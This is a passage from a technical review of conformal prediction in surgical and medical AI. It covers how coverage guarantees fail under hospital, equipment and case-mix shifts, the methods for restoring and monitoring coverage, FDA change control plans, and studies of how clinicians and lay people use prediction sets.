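The average miss rate over the whole operation stayed within about 0.1 points of the target, but older patients with a blood-pressure cuff had almost twice the accepted rate as they went to sleep and woke up. Their rate was already above 5% during maintenance, when nothing had shifted, because a guarantee about the average doesn't protect each group. Going to sleep or waking up added about three points. The increase was smaller for a limit on an EEG sign of very deep anaesthesia, where misses among older patients with an arterial sensor rose from 8.2% during maintenance to 9.6% as they went to sleep.

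A shift doesn't always reduce coverage. When Jia removed the inputs that gas anaesthesia could not supply, overall misses stayed below 5% despite the different drugs. The change in the ward's case mix also had little effect, since the patient groups' miss rates differed less than in the invented referral example. All these figures come from one hospital, so they don't show how moving to another hospital would further affect coverage.

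The best evidence that a change of equipment can invalidate coverage comes from pathology. In 2022, Olsson and colleagues scanned the same 449 prostate slides on two makes of scanner. A conformal predictor trained on images from one make had valid coverage on that make, but on the other its error rate exceeded the accepted rate at every level they tried. The tissue and diagnoses were identical, so only the scanner could be responsible.

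Coverage also failed on slides from two other laboratories, one of them in Stavanger. The different shares of benign and cancerous biopsies there cannot explain the failure, because each class was calibrated separately. Different pathologists also made the diagnoses at Stavanger, so the failure there could come from the images, the labels or both.

Mehrtens and colleagues repeated this kind of test in 2025 with the tumour images. They trained and calibrated the network on images from three hospitals and tested it on images from two others. Coverage met the target at the original hospitals, where the network was right on 97.6% of images, but fell short at the new ones.

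High accuracy at a new hospital would not guarantee coverage there either. *Evaluating Conformal Reliability of Pathway-Level Transcriptomic Signatures Under Cross-Cohort Shift* (2026) used gene activity to predict deaths from sepsis, leaving out each of four patient cohorts in turn. With a 90% target, a model that grouped genes by biological pathway had an average coverage of 91.0% and was off target by an average of 2.6 points. Models that used individual genes fell well short of the target, although they were competitive at distinguishing patients who survived from those who died. When the researchers calibrated on labels from the left-out cohort, coverage came close to the target for all the models. So the conformal step still worked, and coverage fell because the cohorts differed.

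Good coverage at the first hospital also does not predict good coverage later. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) measured coverage on business data that the COVID-19 pandemic had disrupted. Before the disruption, coverage ranged from 84% to 99.9% and was mostly near the 90% target. Afterwards, it ranged from 12% to 100%.

### What a representative calibration set contains

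The next patient's operation must be as likely to have entered the calibration set as any operation already in it. The simplest way to approximate this is to include every eligible operation from a fixed period. Teaching archives are a poor substitute because surgeons tend to keep clear recordings of operations that went well. The true answers in such videos get low scores, so the resulting threshold is too low for ordinary practice.

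The difficult operations are the easiest to lose. When a surgeon converts from keyhole to open surgery, the video stops early, and a researcher may discard it as incomplete. Let e be the share of operations that the team excludes in this way. Even if coverage among them is zero, and everything else is exchangeable, overall coverage is still at least

(1 − α)(1 − e)

With a 90% target and 5% of operations excluded from calibration, average coverage across all operations could fall as low as 85.5%. A team that records its exclusions can therefore put a bound on the loss in average coverage. But it has no guarantee for the excluded operations, where it matters most that a robot hands over to a surgeon at the right time.

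A dataset's design can also exclude cases. Every video in the SAGES collection that Xiang and colleagues used ends at the first clip, so the collection has no videos of operations that the surgeon converted or abandoned before clipping. A false confirmation during one of those operations might have persuaded the surgeon to clip. Dropping frames obscured by blood or smoke creates the same problem within a video. Jia counts misses only over periods with valid measurements, so the reported rates don't apply when the signal is poor.

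If 2% of patients have rare anatomy, a team needs about 450 consecutive operations to collect nine such patients, the minimum for a separate threshold at α = 0.1. The team could add more of these cases from the archive, but a single threshold computed from the enlarged set would reflect a different case mix from the hospital's. The extra cases are safe to use if the team calibrates the rare group separately or corrects for its larger share.

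A longer collection period brings in more cases, but some involve older instruments and habits. Barber and colleagues measured how gradual change affects coverage, using two and a half years of Australian electricity data. With a 90% target, ordinary conformal prediction covered 85.2% of the values in their original order and 89.9% when the same data were shuffled randomly. Most of the loss came in the middle of the period, when the values were noisier, and coverage later recovered. A ten-year surgical archive could contain several such changes.

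As with the pituitary videos, the number of patients matters more than the number of recordings. The 837 biopsies used for calibration in the prostate study came from only 123 men. Jia gives every patient equal weight, regardless of the operation's length.

A coverage claim about hospitals that supplied no data must treat each hospital as one unit, so K in Lee and colleagues' bound for grouped data is the number of hospitals. At a 90% target, the bound guarantees average coverage of at least 67.5% with three hospitals and 88.4% with 54, the number in the SAGES collection. This guarantee assumes the new hospital is exchangeable with the others, but hospitals that volunteer for a research project probably have more interest in recording and reviewing their operations than a typical hospital does.

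## Restoring and monitoring coverage after a change

A team that expects a distribution shift can reweight its old calibration cases, adjust the threshold after each new result, or recalibrate on local operations. It can also monitor the system for signs that coverage has fallen. All of these require information from the new setting. Images are available immediately, but the correct answers may arrive within a fraction of a second, require a panel of experts, or take weeks of follow-up.

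### Reweighting the calibration cases

Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, showed how to reuse old calibration cases when only the mix of inputs has changed. Each case counts in proportion to how much more common its kind of input is in the new population:

w(x) = P_new(x) / P_old(x)

For a new input x, calibration case i gets the share

p_i = w(x_i) / (w(x_1) + … + w(x_n) + w(x))

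The remaining share, w(x) divided by the same sum, goes to an infinite score that stands in for the new case. The threshold is the smallest score at which the shares, added up from the lowest score, reach 1 − α. If all the weights are equal, this is the ordinary conformal threshold.

The proof changes one step of the rank argument. Under exchangeability, each of the n + 1 cases is equally likely to be the new one. After the shift, each case's probability of being the new one is proportional to its weight. Using these probabilities in place of the equal ones again gives average coverage of at least 1 − α in the new population.

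Weighting requires the relation between input and answer to stay the same, so it can't correct for a stricter standard for the critical view of safety. Every kind of input in the new population must also have been possible in the old one. Finally, as Barber and colleagues stress, the team must know the ratio w or approximate it well.

In the invented referral example, the share of rare anatomy rose from 2% to 20%. Suppose that a scan before the operation identifies these patients and that nothing else differs between the hospitals. A rare calibration case then has a weight of 0.20/0.02 = 10, and an ordinary one has a weight of 0.80/0.98, or about 0.82. Tibshirani and colleagues use a rule of thumb for how many equally weighted cases would be as informative:

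n_eff = (Σ w_i)² / Σ w_i²

With 100 labelled operations for calibration, two of them rare, this gives 100²/265, or about 38. The threshold is therefore about as unstable as one calculated from 38 operations.

The new patient's own weight matters too. For a patient with rare anatomy, the infinite score accounts for 9.1% of the total weight (10/110). At a 90% target, the threshold is then the largest or second-largest calibration score. With only 50 calibration cases, one of them rare, the infinite score accounts for 17% (10/60), so the set contains every answer. A robot that hands over when its set is large would hand over in all of these cases, which is probably right with so little evidence.

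Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of noise from aircraft wings, using about 375 for calibration. After an artificial shift, ordinary conformal prediction with a 90% target covered 82.2% of cases. Weighting raised this to 90.8% with the exact ratio and 91.0% with an estimated one. To estimate the ratio, they trained a classifier to distinguish old inputs from new ones and used its odds, p/(1 − p), as the weight.

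Each input in Tibshirani and colleagues' wing data had only five numbers. An endoscope image has far more, and if a new endoscope tints every image, a classifier can tell old from new with certainty. The old and new images then don't overlap, so no weighting of the old cases can represent the new ones. Even in the wing data, one type of classifier sometimes gave a probability of exactly one, which would have made the weight infinite, so Tibshirani and colleagues capped the probabilities at 0.99. This keeps the calculation finite, but the guarantee no longer strictly applies because the weights aren't the true ratio.

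They also describe an easier case, in which hospitals differ only in the share of patients with some recorded characteristic, such as sex. The weights are then ratios of shares, as in the referral example, and a hospital could calculate them from its records. Angelopoulos and colleagues credit Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) with a version for when the mix of answers changes. A team with enough cases of each class could instead set a separate threshold for each class, which requires no weights.

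Weighting is less suitable when the system itself changes how surgeons operate. *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) explains that the standard method assumes the new population does not depend on the calibration data. The system's influence on surgeons breaks this assumption. Barber and colleagues mention a version for settings where the statistician controls which inputs come next, but nobody has that control over surgeons.

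A team that can't estimate weights could assume a limit on the shift and calibrate more strictly. If the share of true answers scoring below any value differs by at most five percentage points between the two populations, a threshold calibrated for 95% coverage in the old population gives at least 90% in the new one. With a ten-point limit, a 90% target requires 100% coverage in the old population, so the prediction set has to contain every possible answer. Long and colleagues compare this kind of stricter calibration with adding a margin to the threshold itself.

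### Adjusting the error level after each result

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, proposed a method that makes no assumption about how the data change. The system has a working error level α(t), which it uses to compute the threshold for case t. Once the true answer is known, it updates the level:

α(t+1) = α(t) + γ(α − err(t))

Here err(t) is one if the set missed the true answer and zero otherwise, and γ is the step size. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.05, a covered case raises the level by 0.005 and a miss lowers it by 0.045:

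| Case | Working error level | Result | Next level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | covered | 0.105 |
| 2 | 0.105 | missed | 0.060 |
| 3 | 0.060 | missed | 0.015 |
| 4 | 0.015 | missed | −0.030 |
| 5 | −0.030 | covered, because the set contains every answer | −0.025 |

A negative level makes the threshold infinite, so the next sets can't miss and the level climbs again. Above one, the sets are empty and every case is a miss, which pushes the level down. The level therefore always stays between −γ and 1 + γ. After T cases it has moved by γ times the difference between αT and the number of misses. Since that movement is limited, so is the difference:

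|misses/T − α| ≤ (max{α(1), 1 − α(1)} + γ) / (γT)

This guarantee holds for any sequence of patients, images and answers, but only as a long-run average. Gibbs and Candès used γ = 0.005 in their experiments, which limits the gap between the miss rate and the target to 181/T after T cases. The miss rate is then certain to be within five percentage points of the target only after 3,620 cases, or about 12 years at a hospital that removes 300 gallbladders a year. With γ = 0.05, 380 cases are enough, but the prediction sets change size more abruptly.

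*Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes this guarantee as weaker than the usual one. The method also reacts only after errors occur. If a new endoscope caused every finite set to miss the correct answer, the smaller step size would allow 23 misses in a row before the sets included every possible answer.

Gibbs and Candès tested the adaptive method on daily stock volatility, where each true value arrives the next day. They showed results for four of the 12 stocks they examined, choosing ones for which a fixed error level clearly failed. For those four, the adaptive method kept coverage near 90% over periods of about two years, including during the 2008 financial crisis.

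In surgery, forecasts of instrument movement fit this pattern best. The detector locates the instrument again eight frames later, so at 25 frames a second the system could collect 3,620 results in about 20 minutes. The bound doesn't require exchangeability, so it would hold even though all the results come from one patient. However, it would apply only to average coverage over the operation, measured against the detector's own output. Jia's blood-pressure forecasts are another candidate, because a sensor that continuously measures pressure in the artery would provide the actual value within 30 seconds.

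The method is much less suitable for a decision about a duct. A panel can judge the critical view only after reviewing the video, and a bile duct injury may become apparent only days or weeks after surgery. If each result took 30 days, a hospital that does 300 operations a year would treat about 25 more patients before the first result could change the threshold.

Errors that go unnoticed are a worse problem than errors noticed late. Suppose the hospital records a miss only when a complication reveals it, which happens for one miss in ten, and counts all other cases as covered. The update raises the working error level until recorded misses average the 10% target. Because only one miss in ten is recorded, they can reach 10% only if every prediction set misses. An adaptive system with incomplete follow-up could become steadily less safe while appearing on target in the hospital's records.

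### Recalibrating on local operations

The most direct repair is to collect labelled operations at the new hospital and compute a new threshold from them, leaving the network unchanged. If later operations are exchangeable with these local calibration cases, the original guarantee applies in full until something changes again. In the sepsis study, recalibrating with local labels largely restored coverage.

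*Conformal Triage for Medical Imaging AI Deployment* (Angelopoulos, Pomerantz and colleagues, 2024) describes an early medical example, a system that sorts head scans by a network's estimate of the probability of a serious abnormality. Exams above an upper cutoff count as high risk, exams below a lower cutoff count as low risk, and the rest stay undecided. The method tests candidate cutoffs with binomial bounds, much like the threshold scan for the critical view, but it aims to limit the share of wrong calls within each group, as selective classification does.

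They calibrated on 3,000 exams from Massachusetts General Hospital and tested on the rest of the same collection. They also tested on 827 exams that a senior neuroradiologist had labelled with particular care. With targets of 90% correct for high-risk calls and 95% for low-risk calls, the version that used logistic regression gave these results:

| | Same collection | Carefully labelled exams |
|---|---|---|
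| Correct among high-risk calls | 91.4% | 97.9% |
| Correct among low-risk calls | 94.7% | 89.3% |
| Undecided | 4.8% | 8.2% |

On the carefully labelled exams, the error rate among low-risk calls was 10.7%, more than twice the limit. The team attributes this to the calibration labels, which came from radiology reports and probably missed some abnormalities. A hospital that labels its operations from surgeons' reports could have the same problem, because a surgeon who mistook one duct for another would name the wrong duct in the report.

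The paper's summary emphasizes a fall in false positives from 233 to 8. Those were 45% and 5% of the high-risk calls, which implies that the number of such calls fell from about 520 to about 160. If both figures refer to the same exams, the stricter system also called far fewer truly abnormal exams high risk, roughly 150 instead of 285. (The summary also reports that 14% of exams were undecided, which doesn't match the detailed results for these targets.)

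How many local operations a hospital needs depends on how far coverage would fall under the old threshold. In the referral example, the old threshold would give 81% coverage. A new threshold from 30 local cases gives 90% on average, with a standard deviation of five percentage points between calibration sets, and has only about a 6% chance of giving less than 81%. Even a small local set can therefore be better than an old threshold. A hospital with 300 operations a year could collect 30 cases in about five weeks, but it would need eight months to collect 200, which give a more dependable threshold.

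A hospital would usually do better to recalibrate on newly labeled operations than to use them to test the old threshold and recalibrate only if it fails. Both options require labels, and a small test can miss a large drop in coverage. Suppose the hospital checks 50 operations and rejects the threshold if at least ten prediction sets omit the correct answer, which would happen only 2.5% of the time at the intended coverage. If coverage had fallen to 81%, this test would detect the drop only about half the time.

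The team can hide the system's output while collecting these cases, so that no surgeon relies on the old threshold. The team should check coverage again once surgeons can see the output.

The team could also use older operations but give them less weight. In the method of Barber and colleagues, the team fixes the weights in advance and doesn't need to estimate a likelihood ratio. If each operation counts 1% less than the next more recent one, even an unlimited archive is equivalent to about 199 equally weighted cases. The weighting reduces the influence of old equipment and habits but doesn't fully restore the guarantee, because coverage can still drop if the older cases differ from current ones.

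### Monitoring with conformal martingales

After any of these repairs, the data may change again without warning. A conformal test martingale is a running measure of evidence that new cases no longer resemble earlier ones. For each new labelled case, the system computes the conformal p-value of the true answer, using all the cases so far. If the cases are exchangeable and the system breaks ties at random, these p-values are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1.

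The martingale is the capital of an imaginary gambler who starts with one unit and bets that the p-values will be small. In a simple version, each p-value multiplies the capital by 1.5 − p. This is a fair bet under exchangeability, because the multiplier averages one. If operations become harder, small p-values become common and the capital grows. Values of 0.02, 0.10, 0.05 and 0.20 would multiply it by 1.48 × 1.40 × 1.45 × 1.30, or about 3.9.

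Ville's inequality limits how often a fair game can make the gambler rich:

P(the capital ever reaches c) ≤ 1/c

With an alarm threshold of c = 100, the example in *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026), the chance of ever raising a false alarm is therefore at most 1%, however long the hospital monitors the system. This limit holds even if the hospital checks the result after every operation.

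Detection takes time, however. The multiplier can't exceed 1.5, so this gambler needs at least 12 cases to reach 100, even if every p-value is close to zero. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) measured delays on data about medical spending, bicycle hire and superconductors. After a harmful change in the relation between input and answer, its martingales needed about 115 to 190 labelled cases on average to raise an alarm, with a 1% limit on false alarms. An earlier method that tracks the miss rate directly needed 475 to 813. At 300 operations a year, even the martingales' delays would last about five to eight months.

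A long quiet period lengthens the delay. The bets are fair on average, but the capital typically shrinks by about 4% with each ordinary case because losses compound. After 300 quiet cases, the capital would be near one millionth, and the gambler would then need at least 45 extreme cases, instead of 12, to reach 100. In *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales*, Bhattacharyya and Ramdas (2026) prove that the delay of standard martingales can grow in proportion to the length of the quiet period.

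Their remedy is to start a new gambler at every case and combine the gamblers' results using weights fixed in advance. If the weights add up to no more than one, the limit on false alarms still holds. A gambler who starts just before the change has lost nothing during the quiet period. With suitable bets and scores, the delay in detecting the change then grows only with the logarithm of the quiet period's length. In one simulation, the restarted version detected the change about 350 times faster after the longest quiet period. The analysis assumes independent observations, so a surgical team should count each operation as one case.

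An ordinary martingale can also raise an alarm when a change is harmless. In an experiment by Prinster and colleagues on medical spending, the shift made the cases easier to predict, and the ordinary martingale raised an alarm even though coverage had risen above its 90% target. Their weighted version adjusts the p-values for the changed mix of inputs, as in weighted conformal prediction. It raised no alarm, and the matching prediction intervals became narrower while coverage stayed on target. In a test with artificially brightened photographs, the weighted version adapted to mild brightening and raised an alarm when the brightening was severe.

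Prinster and colleagues run a second martingale on the inputs alone to help find the cause of an alarm. If both martingales raise an alarm, the inputs have probably changed too much for reweighting to work. If only the main martingale does, the relation between input and answer has probably changed. The input monitor needs no labels, so a hospital could run it from the first day with a new endoscope. But it would not raise an alarm if a panel adopted a stricter standard for the critical view.

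The absence of an alarm is weak evidence that coverage is intact. Ville's inequality limits false alarms but not missed changes, and a loss of coverage confined to the 2% of patients with rare anatomy would affect few p-values. An alarm also doesn't restore coverage, and *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* treats the response, such as recalibration or retraining, as a separate decision. A surgical team should make that decision in advance, for instance by planning to switch off autonomous action until it has enough local cases to set a new threshold.

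### Flagging unfamiliar images

Martingales accumulate evidence over many operations, but a robot also needs to detect a single image that is unlike anything in its calibration set. A simple detector measures the distance from the new image to the most similar training images and compares it with the same distance for the calibration images, which gives a conformal p-value without any labels. If the robot hands over control whenever the p-value is at most 0.05, it will do so on average for at most 5% of images like those in the calibration set.

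Nothing limits how many unfamiliar images pass. Suppose that 80 of 100 new cases are familiar, with 90% coverage, and 20 are unfamiliar, with 50%. Overall coverage is 82%. A good detector might flag 15 of the unfamiliar cases and four of the familiar ones. If coverage within each type doesn't change, the remaining 81 cases have a coverage of

(76 × 90% + 5 × 50%) / 81 ≈ 88%

This is an improvement, and the surgeon takes over most of the unfamiliar cases. But coverage is still below 90%, and it would be 84% if the sets for all five unfamiliar cases that pass missed the correct answer. The team would need labelled cases from the new setting to know which figure was more accurate.

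Because filtering selects cases, the team should compute the threshold only from calibration cases that pass the same filter, much as StratCP does for deferred patients.

### Changing the threshold of an authorized device

In the United States, a manufacturer normally needs a new FDA submission before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. A new conformal threshold could be such a change, since the threshold determines when a robot acts. A law passed in December 2022 created an alternative, the predetermined change control plan. The FDA reviews the plan along with the device, and the manufacturer can then make the changes described in the plan without another submission.

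The FDA's final guidance on these plans for AI devices, from December 2024, recommends that each plan include a description of the planned changes, a protocol for developing, testing and releasing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. The changes can differ from one site to another, but they must keep the device within its intended use.

Local recalibration seems well suited to such a plan because the calculation is fixed and only the data change. The plan could specify the formula, the minimum number of local operations, who labels them, the range allowed for the threshold, and a test that the new threshold must pass. An error level that changes after every result would be harder to justify because the plan would have to cover every threshold the system might reach. Extending a system from gallbladder removal to another operation would probably go beyond such a plan, even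 if the team recalibrated it.

### Matching methods to surgical tasks

The methods differ most in the data they need from the new setting:

| Method | Assumption | Data needed | Type of guarantee | Surgical tasks where feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted conformal prediction | Same relation between input and answer, overlapping populations, known weights | Old labelled cases, plus new inputs or the shares of recorded patient characteristics | Average coverage in the new population | Tasks where the case mix changes but the equipment doesn't |
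| Stricter threshold | Known limit on the size of the shift | Old labelled cases | Average coverage for any shift within the limit | Small changes that the team understands well |
| Adaptive conformal inference | None about how the data change | The true answer soon after every prediction | Long-run miss rate | Instrument movement, continuously measured blood pressure |
| Local recalibration | Later cases exchangeable with the local ones | Labelled local operations, at least nine for a 90% target and preferably 200 | Average coverage, or a limit with chosen confidence | Phase recognition, critical view of safety, ambiguous commands |
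| Conformal martingale | Exchangeable cases before the change, or correct weights in the weighted version | A continuing supply of labelled cases | Limit on false alarms | Tasks where experts regularly review recordings |
| Detector of unfamiliar images | Familiar images exchangeable with the calibration images | Images without labels | Limit on unnecessary flags | Any video-based task, as a reason to hand over |

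## How people use prediction sets when they decide

Recalibration and monitoring can keep coverage near its target, but a correct answer in the set helps the patient only if the surgeon picks it out and acts on it. The set lists possible answers without showing how likely each one is or how harmful each mistake would be. Cresswell calls prediction sets "not inherently actionable" for this reason and proposes that a person turn them into decisions. Judging how well people do this requires both decision theory and experiments.

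### Two ducts in one set

Suppose a system labels the structure that the surgeon is about to cut, and its prediction set contains every label with a probability of at least 2%. The surgeon can cut now or spend a few more minutes on dissection, which will show what the structure is. If p is the probability that cutting would be a mistake, and that mistake would do L times as much harm as the delay, then stopping is better whenever p is greater than 1/L.

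For the common bile duct, L might be 200 and the cutoff 0.5%. For a small vessel that is easy to seal, L might be 5 and the cutoff 20%.

| Probability of the dangerous structure | Prediction set | Best choice if L = 200 | Best choice if L = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | both structures | stop | stop |
| 3% | both structures | stop | cut |
| 1% | safe structure only | stop | cut |

The surgeon sees the same set in the first two rows, although the risk differs by a factor of 15. In the third row, the set contains only the cystic duct, and a surgeon who relied on it would cut when stopping is better. A prediction set uses a single cutoff, which depends on the error level and the calibration scores but not on how harmful each mistake would be. With a calibrated probability, the surgeon can apply a different cutoff to each decision.

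This advantage exists only if the probabilities are accurate. Among 1,000 views with a stated risk of 0.5%, about five should show the common bile duct, so checking that risk takes a large number of labelled views. Hullman and colleagues note that the data needed for full calibration grow exponentially with the number of classes. A distribution shift can make calibrated probabilities inaccurate, just as it can push coverage below the promised level.

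A perfectly calibrated probability reflects only what the model can observe. Suppose the model gives the common bile duct a 10% probability in 100 views, and the structure is that duct in ten of them. The surgeon feels an unusual resistance, which the camera can't record, in eight of those ten cases and in nine of the other 90. When the surgeon feels it, the risk is 8/17, or 47%. Hullman and colleagues use this kind of private information to show that trusting a calibrated model can make an expert's decision worse. A prediction set is even harder to combine with what the surgeon feels, because it gives no starting probability to adjust.

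### Why the best use of a set is underdefined

If a decision maker knows only a calibrated probability and wants the best average result, the one correct rule is to act as if the probability were true. Hullman and colleagues argue that no such rule exists for a conformal set. They describe several plausible ways to use such a set, which can lead to very different beliefs.

Suppose a surgeon initially thinks a structure has a 60% chance of being the cystic duct, a 30% chance of being the cystic artery and a 10% chance of being the common bile duct. A system with 90% coverage then returns a set containing the two ducts.

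| How the surgeon uses the set | Resulting probability of the common bile duct |
|---|---|
| Divides belief equally among the answers in the set | 50% |
| Keeps the original proportions within the set and scales them to 90% | 13% |
| Looks up past cases with this set, of which 2 in 40 were the common bile duct | 5% |
| Prepares for the worst answer in the set | not needed |

People who use the second method mistake average coverage for the probability that this particular set is right. Looking up past cases gives the best average results of these methods if the record is accurate, but 20 possible structures could form more than a million different sets, most of which would have no record. Someone who already knew exactly how images relate to anatomy would learn nothing from the set.

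The argument assumes a decision maker who cares about average results. It matters less when one mistake is far worse than the others. Here, every surgeon in the table would stop before cutting a possible bile duct. The ambiguity is more troublesome for decisions with moderate consequences, such as whether to prepare the next instrument. Hullman and colleagues don't conclude that sets are useless. People often misuse probabilities too, and a short list can save attention when there are many possibilities.

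### Guarding against the worst plausible outcome

Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues (2025), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction*, defend sets for a different kind of decision maker, one who wants a good enough result with high probability. They give each combination of action a and true answer y a utility u(a, y), a number for how good the result is. The decision maker wants a promised utility ν that holds in at least a share 1 − α of cases:

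P(u(a(X), Y) ≥ ν(X)) ≥ 1 − α

The rule is to find the worst result of each action over all answers in the set, and choose the action whose worst result is best. Suppose the utilities are as follows:

| Action | If it is the cystic duct | If it is the common bile duct |
|---|---|---|
| Cut now | 100 | 0 |
| Dissect further | 80 | 80 |

If the set contains both ducts, the worst result is 0 for cutting and 80 for dissecting, so the surgeon dissects and the promised utility is 80. If it contains only the cystic duct, the surgeon cuts and the promised utility is 100. The surgeon gets at least the promised utility whenever the true answer is in the set, which coverage ensures at least 90% of the time when α = 0.1.

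Kiyani and colleagues prove that, if the decision maker sees only the set and α is below 0.5, this rule is the best response to the least favourable population that the coverage guarantee allows. They also prove that someone with this goal who knew the full distribution of answers would do just as well using only a well-designed set. Designing that set requires knowing the utilities, because it contains the answers for which the chosen action achieves the promised utility. It can therefore differ from a set based on an ordinary nonconformity score. Their algorithm builds such sets from any model's probabilities and keeps the coverage guarantee if the cases are exchangeable.

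This answers the objection that sets discard necessary information well, but the goal is a poor fit for surgery. The guarantee limits how often the result falls short, but not by how much. If cutting the common bile duct had a utility of 70 instead of 0, the rule would give the same advice, because 70 is still below 80. With α = 0.1, a surgeon who always followed the rule could cut the common bile duct in up to one operation in ten without breaking the guarantee, whereas injuries currently occur in fewer than one in 100. A much smaller α would help, but would again require hundreds or thousands of calibration cases.

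The rule can also be too cautious, because it gives an answer with a probability of 2% the same weight as one with 45%. The guarantee still holds only on average across patients, although Kiyani and colleagues say the theory extends to groups named in advance.

In *Conformal Robustness in Prediction-Driven Decision-Making*, Zhao, Jiang and Qi (2026) offer an alternative that accounts for the size of a shortfall. The user sets an acceptable loss, and the method picks the decision for which losses beyond that limit grow most slowly as the truth moves further from the prediction, with that distance measured by the nonconformity score. They tested it on stock planning for an online grocer, and it is unclear whether it would suit cases where an injury either happens or doesn't.

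### Effects on accuracy and time

No published experiment appears to have tested conformal prediction sets with surgeons, either during operations or in simulation. The available studies involve members of the public, or doctors reading images and records, usually without the time pressure of an operation.

*Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (2025) simulates an expert verifier, who recognizes the right answer whenever it is in the set, and a random guesser, who picks any answer from the set. With 95% coverage and four answers in every set, the expert is right 95% of the time and the guesser 24%. With 80% coverage and one answer in every set, both are right 80% of the time. The larger sets therefore help the expert and harm the guesser. A surgeon under the bile duct illusion could do worse than the guesser, because the illusion biases the surgeon towards the wrong duct.

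*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) reports a preregistered randomized trial with 450 paid members of the public. Each person did one of three tasks, either with no help, with the model's three most probable answers, or with a conformal set. The two kinds of help had about the same coverage, and neither showed probabilities. An effect size of 1 in the table means a difference of one standard deviation between people.

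| Task | Average set size | Accuracy gain over no help | Accuracy gain over three answers | Time compared with no help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects in photographs | 1.68 | 0.8 | 0.5 | no clear difference |
| Emotions in online comments | 2.49 | 1.0 | 0.4 | no clear difference |
| Types of names in sentences | 1.82 | 1.0 | 0.7 | faster |

Conformal sets improved accuracy consistently, but their effect on speed varied. People may have benefited from the shorter lists, from the way set size signals difficulty, or from both, and the trial can't separate these effects. In the emotion task, people with conformal sets chose correctly 59% of the time, although the sets contained the right answer 92% of the time. The model's own first choice was right 67% of the time, and it was also more accurate than the assisted participants on the name task. For some kinds of object on which the model did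 badly, people with sets did worse than people without help.

Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024) reached a less favourable result with 600 members of the public in *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*. Participants chose among about 1,000 possible labels for each of 16 images, 12 of which had heavy artificial blur, snow or frost. They saw no predictions, the most probable label with its probability, the ten most probable labels with their probabilities, or a conformal set with a 95% coverage target.

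On ordinary images, participants who saw prediction sets did no better than those who saw probabilities, and sometimes did worse. On degraded images, where the probabilities were less reliable, sets had some advantage, especially small ones. This fits the theoretical comparison, in which probabilities are more useful as long as they are calibrated. But the sets in this experiment kept good coverage on degraded images by growing larger. Where sets shrink on unfamiliar images, as in the kidney disease study, the advantage could disappear. Sets can also be too large to use easily, and about 5% of the ordinary images available for the experiment had sets of more than 100 labels.

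*Conformal Prediction for ECG Interpretation* (Folgado, Famiglini and colleagues, 2025) is the most relevant study with clinicians. Of the 62 cardiologists, one group saw a single suggested diagnosis for each heart tracing and the other saw a set. Sets significantly improved accuracy, with an effect size of 0.53 in complex cases and 0.67 among cardiologists with less than ten years of experience. An effect of 0.53 puts the average doctor in the set group above roughly 70% of the other group. Adding case-specific explanations improved accuracy further. The assistant was simulated, so the experiment tests the format of the advice better than it tests a working conformal system.

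Another study suggests that a list isn't always the best format. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy in radiology*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues compared forms of advice from a language model. According to the trade-press article *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy*, radiologists did better with a step-by-step explanation than with a single diagnosis or a ranked list of five. The lists had a fixed length and no coverage guarantee, so the result applies only indirectly to conformal sets.

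Experts may also find implausible answers in a set. *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification* compared conformal sets with the sets of labels that several experts had given each image. The conformal sets reliably contained the true class but often included unlikely ones too. An experienced surgeon could probably dismiss these, but doing so would take some time and might reduce their trust in the system.

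Setting a separate threshold for each patient group protects coverage but can widen the differences between groups in human accuracy. In all three experiments that Cresswell summarizes, these differences were larger when participants received sets with equal coverage across groups than when they received ordinary conformal sets. This is probably because raising coverage for a group requires larger sets, from which people choose less accurately. In surgery, a larger set could still be useful if it leads the surgeon to dissect further instead of guessing, but none of the experimental tasks offered that option.

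All these experiments mainly measure accuracy, which counts every mistake equally. Hullman and colleagues object that some mistakes do more harm than others, and that a reasonable decision can be marked wrong because it turned out badly. A surgeon who stops twice unnecessarily and avoids one bile duct injury has made a good trade but would score poorly on accuracy.

### Reliance on a displayed guarantee

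Participants in the trial by Cresswell and colleagues knew the stated coverage, and those with conformal sets chose an answer from the set at almost exactly that rate. In the emotion task, both figures were 92%. People who rejected 8% of sets at random would produce the same match, and fewer than one in ten of the sets they rejected would lack the right answer, so the match alone does not show that participants could tell which sets to reject. Participants also saw the correct answer after every choice, so they could learn how far to trust the sets, but surgeons rarely get such feedback.

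The displayed coverage figure becomes misleading after a distribution shift. Suppose coverage falls to 80% while the screen still shows 94%, and surgeons still choose an answer from the set in 95% of cases. They would be choosing from a set that lacks the right answer in at least 15% of all cases. Zhang and colleagues found that their participants tended to rely too much on predictions even when these were poorly calibrated.

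Doctors can make this mistake too. *On the Limits of Selective AI Prediction* (2025) tested 259 clinicians on diagnosing and treating hospital patients. Their accuracy was 66% without AI (95% interval 56–75%) and 56% when they saw wrong predictions (46–66%). The intervals overlap, so the size of the drop is uncertain. By contrast, MIT IMES's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* describes a study of skin disease in which wrong advice misled non-experts but not primary care providers. Results from the public may therefore overstate the danger for experts, but expertise doesn't reliably protect against it.

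*Loving, hating, and sometimes misinterpreting conformal prediction for medical decisions* points out that clinicians may be drawn to prediction sets because the sets resemble a differential diagnosis, the list of conditions a doctor is considering. Hullman and colleagues cite interviews in which clinicians described using sets to rule out dangerous conditions. A surgeon might likewise decide to cut because the common bile duct isn't in the set. Average coverage doesn't justify that decision, because ruling out the duct requires a coverage guarantee for that class.

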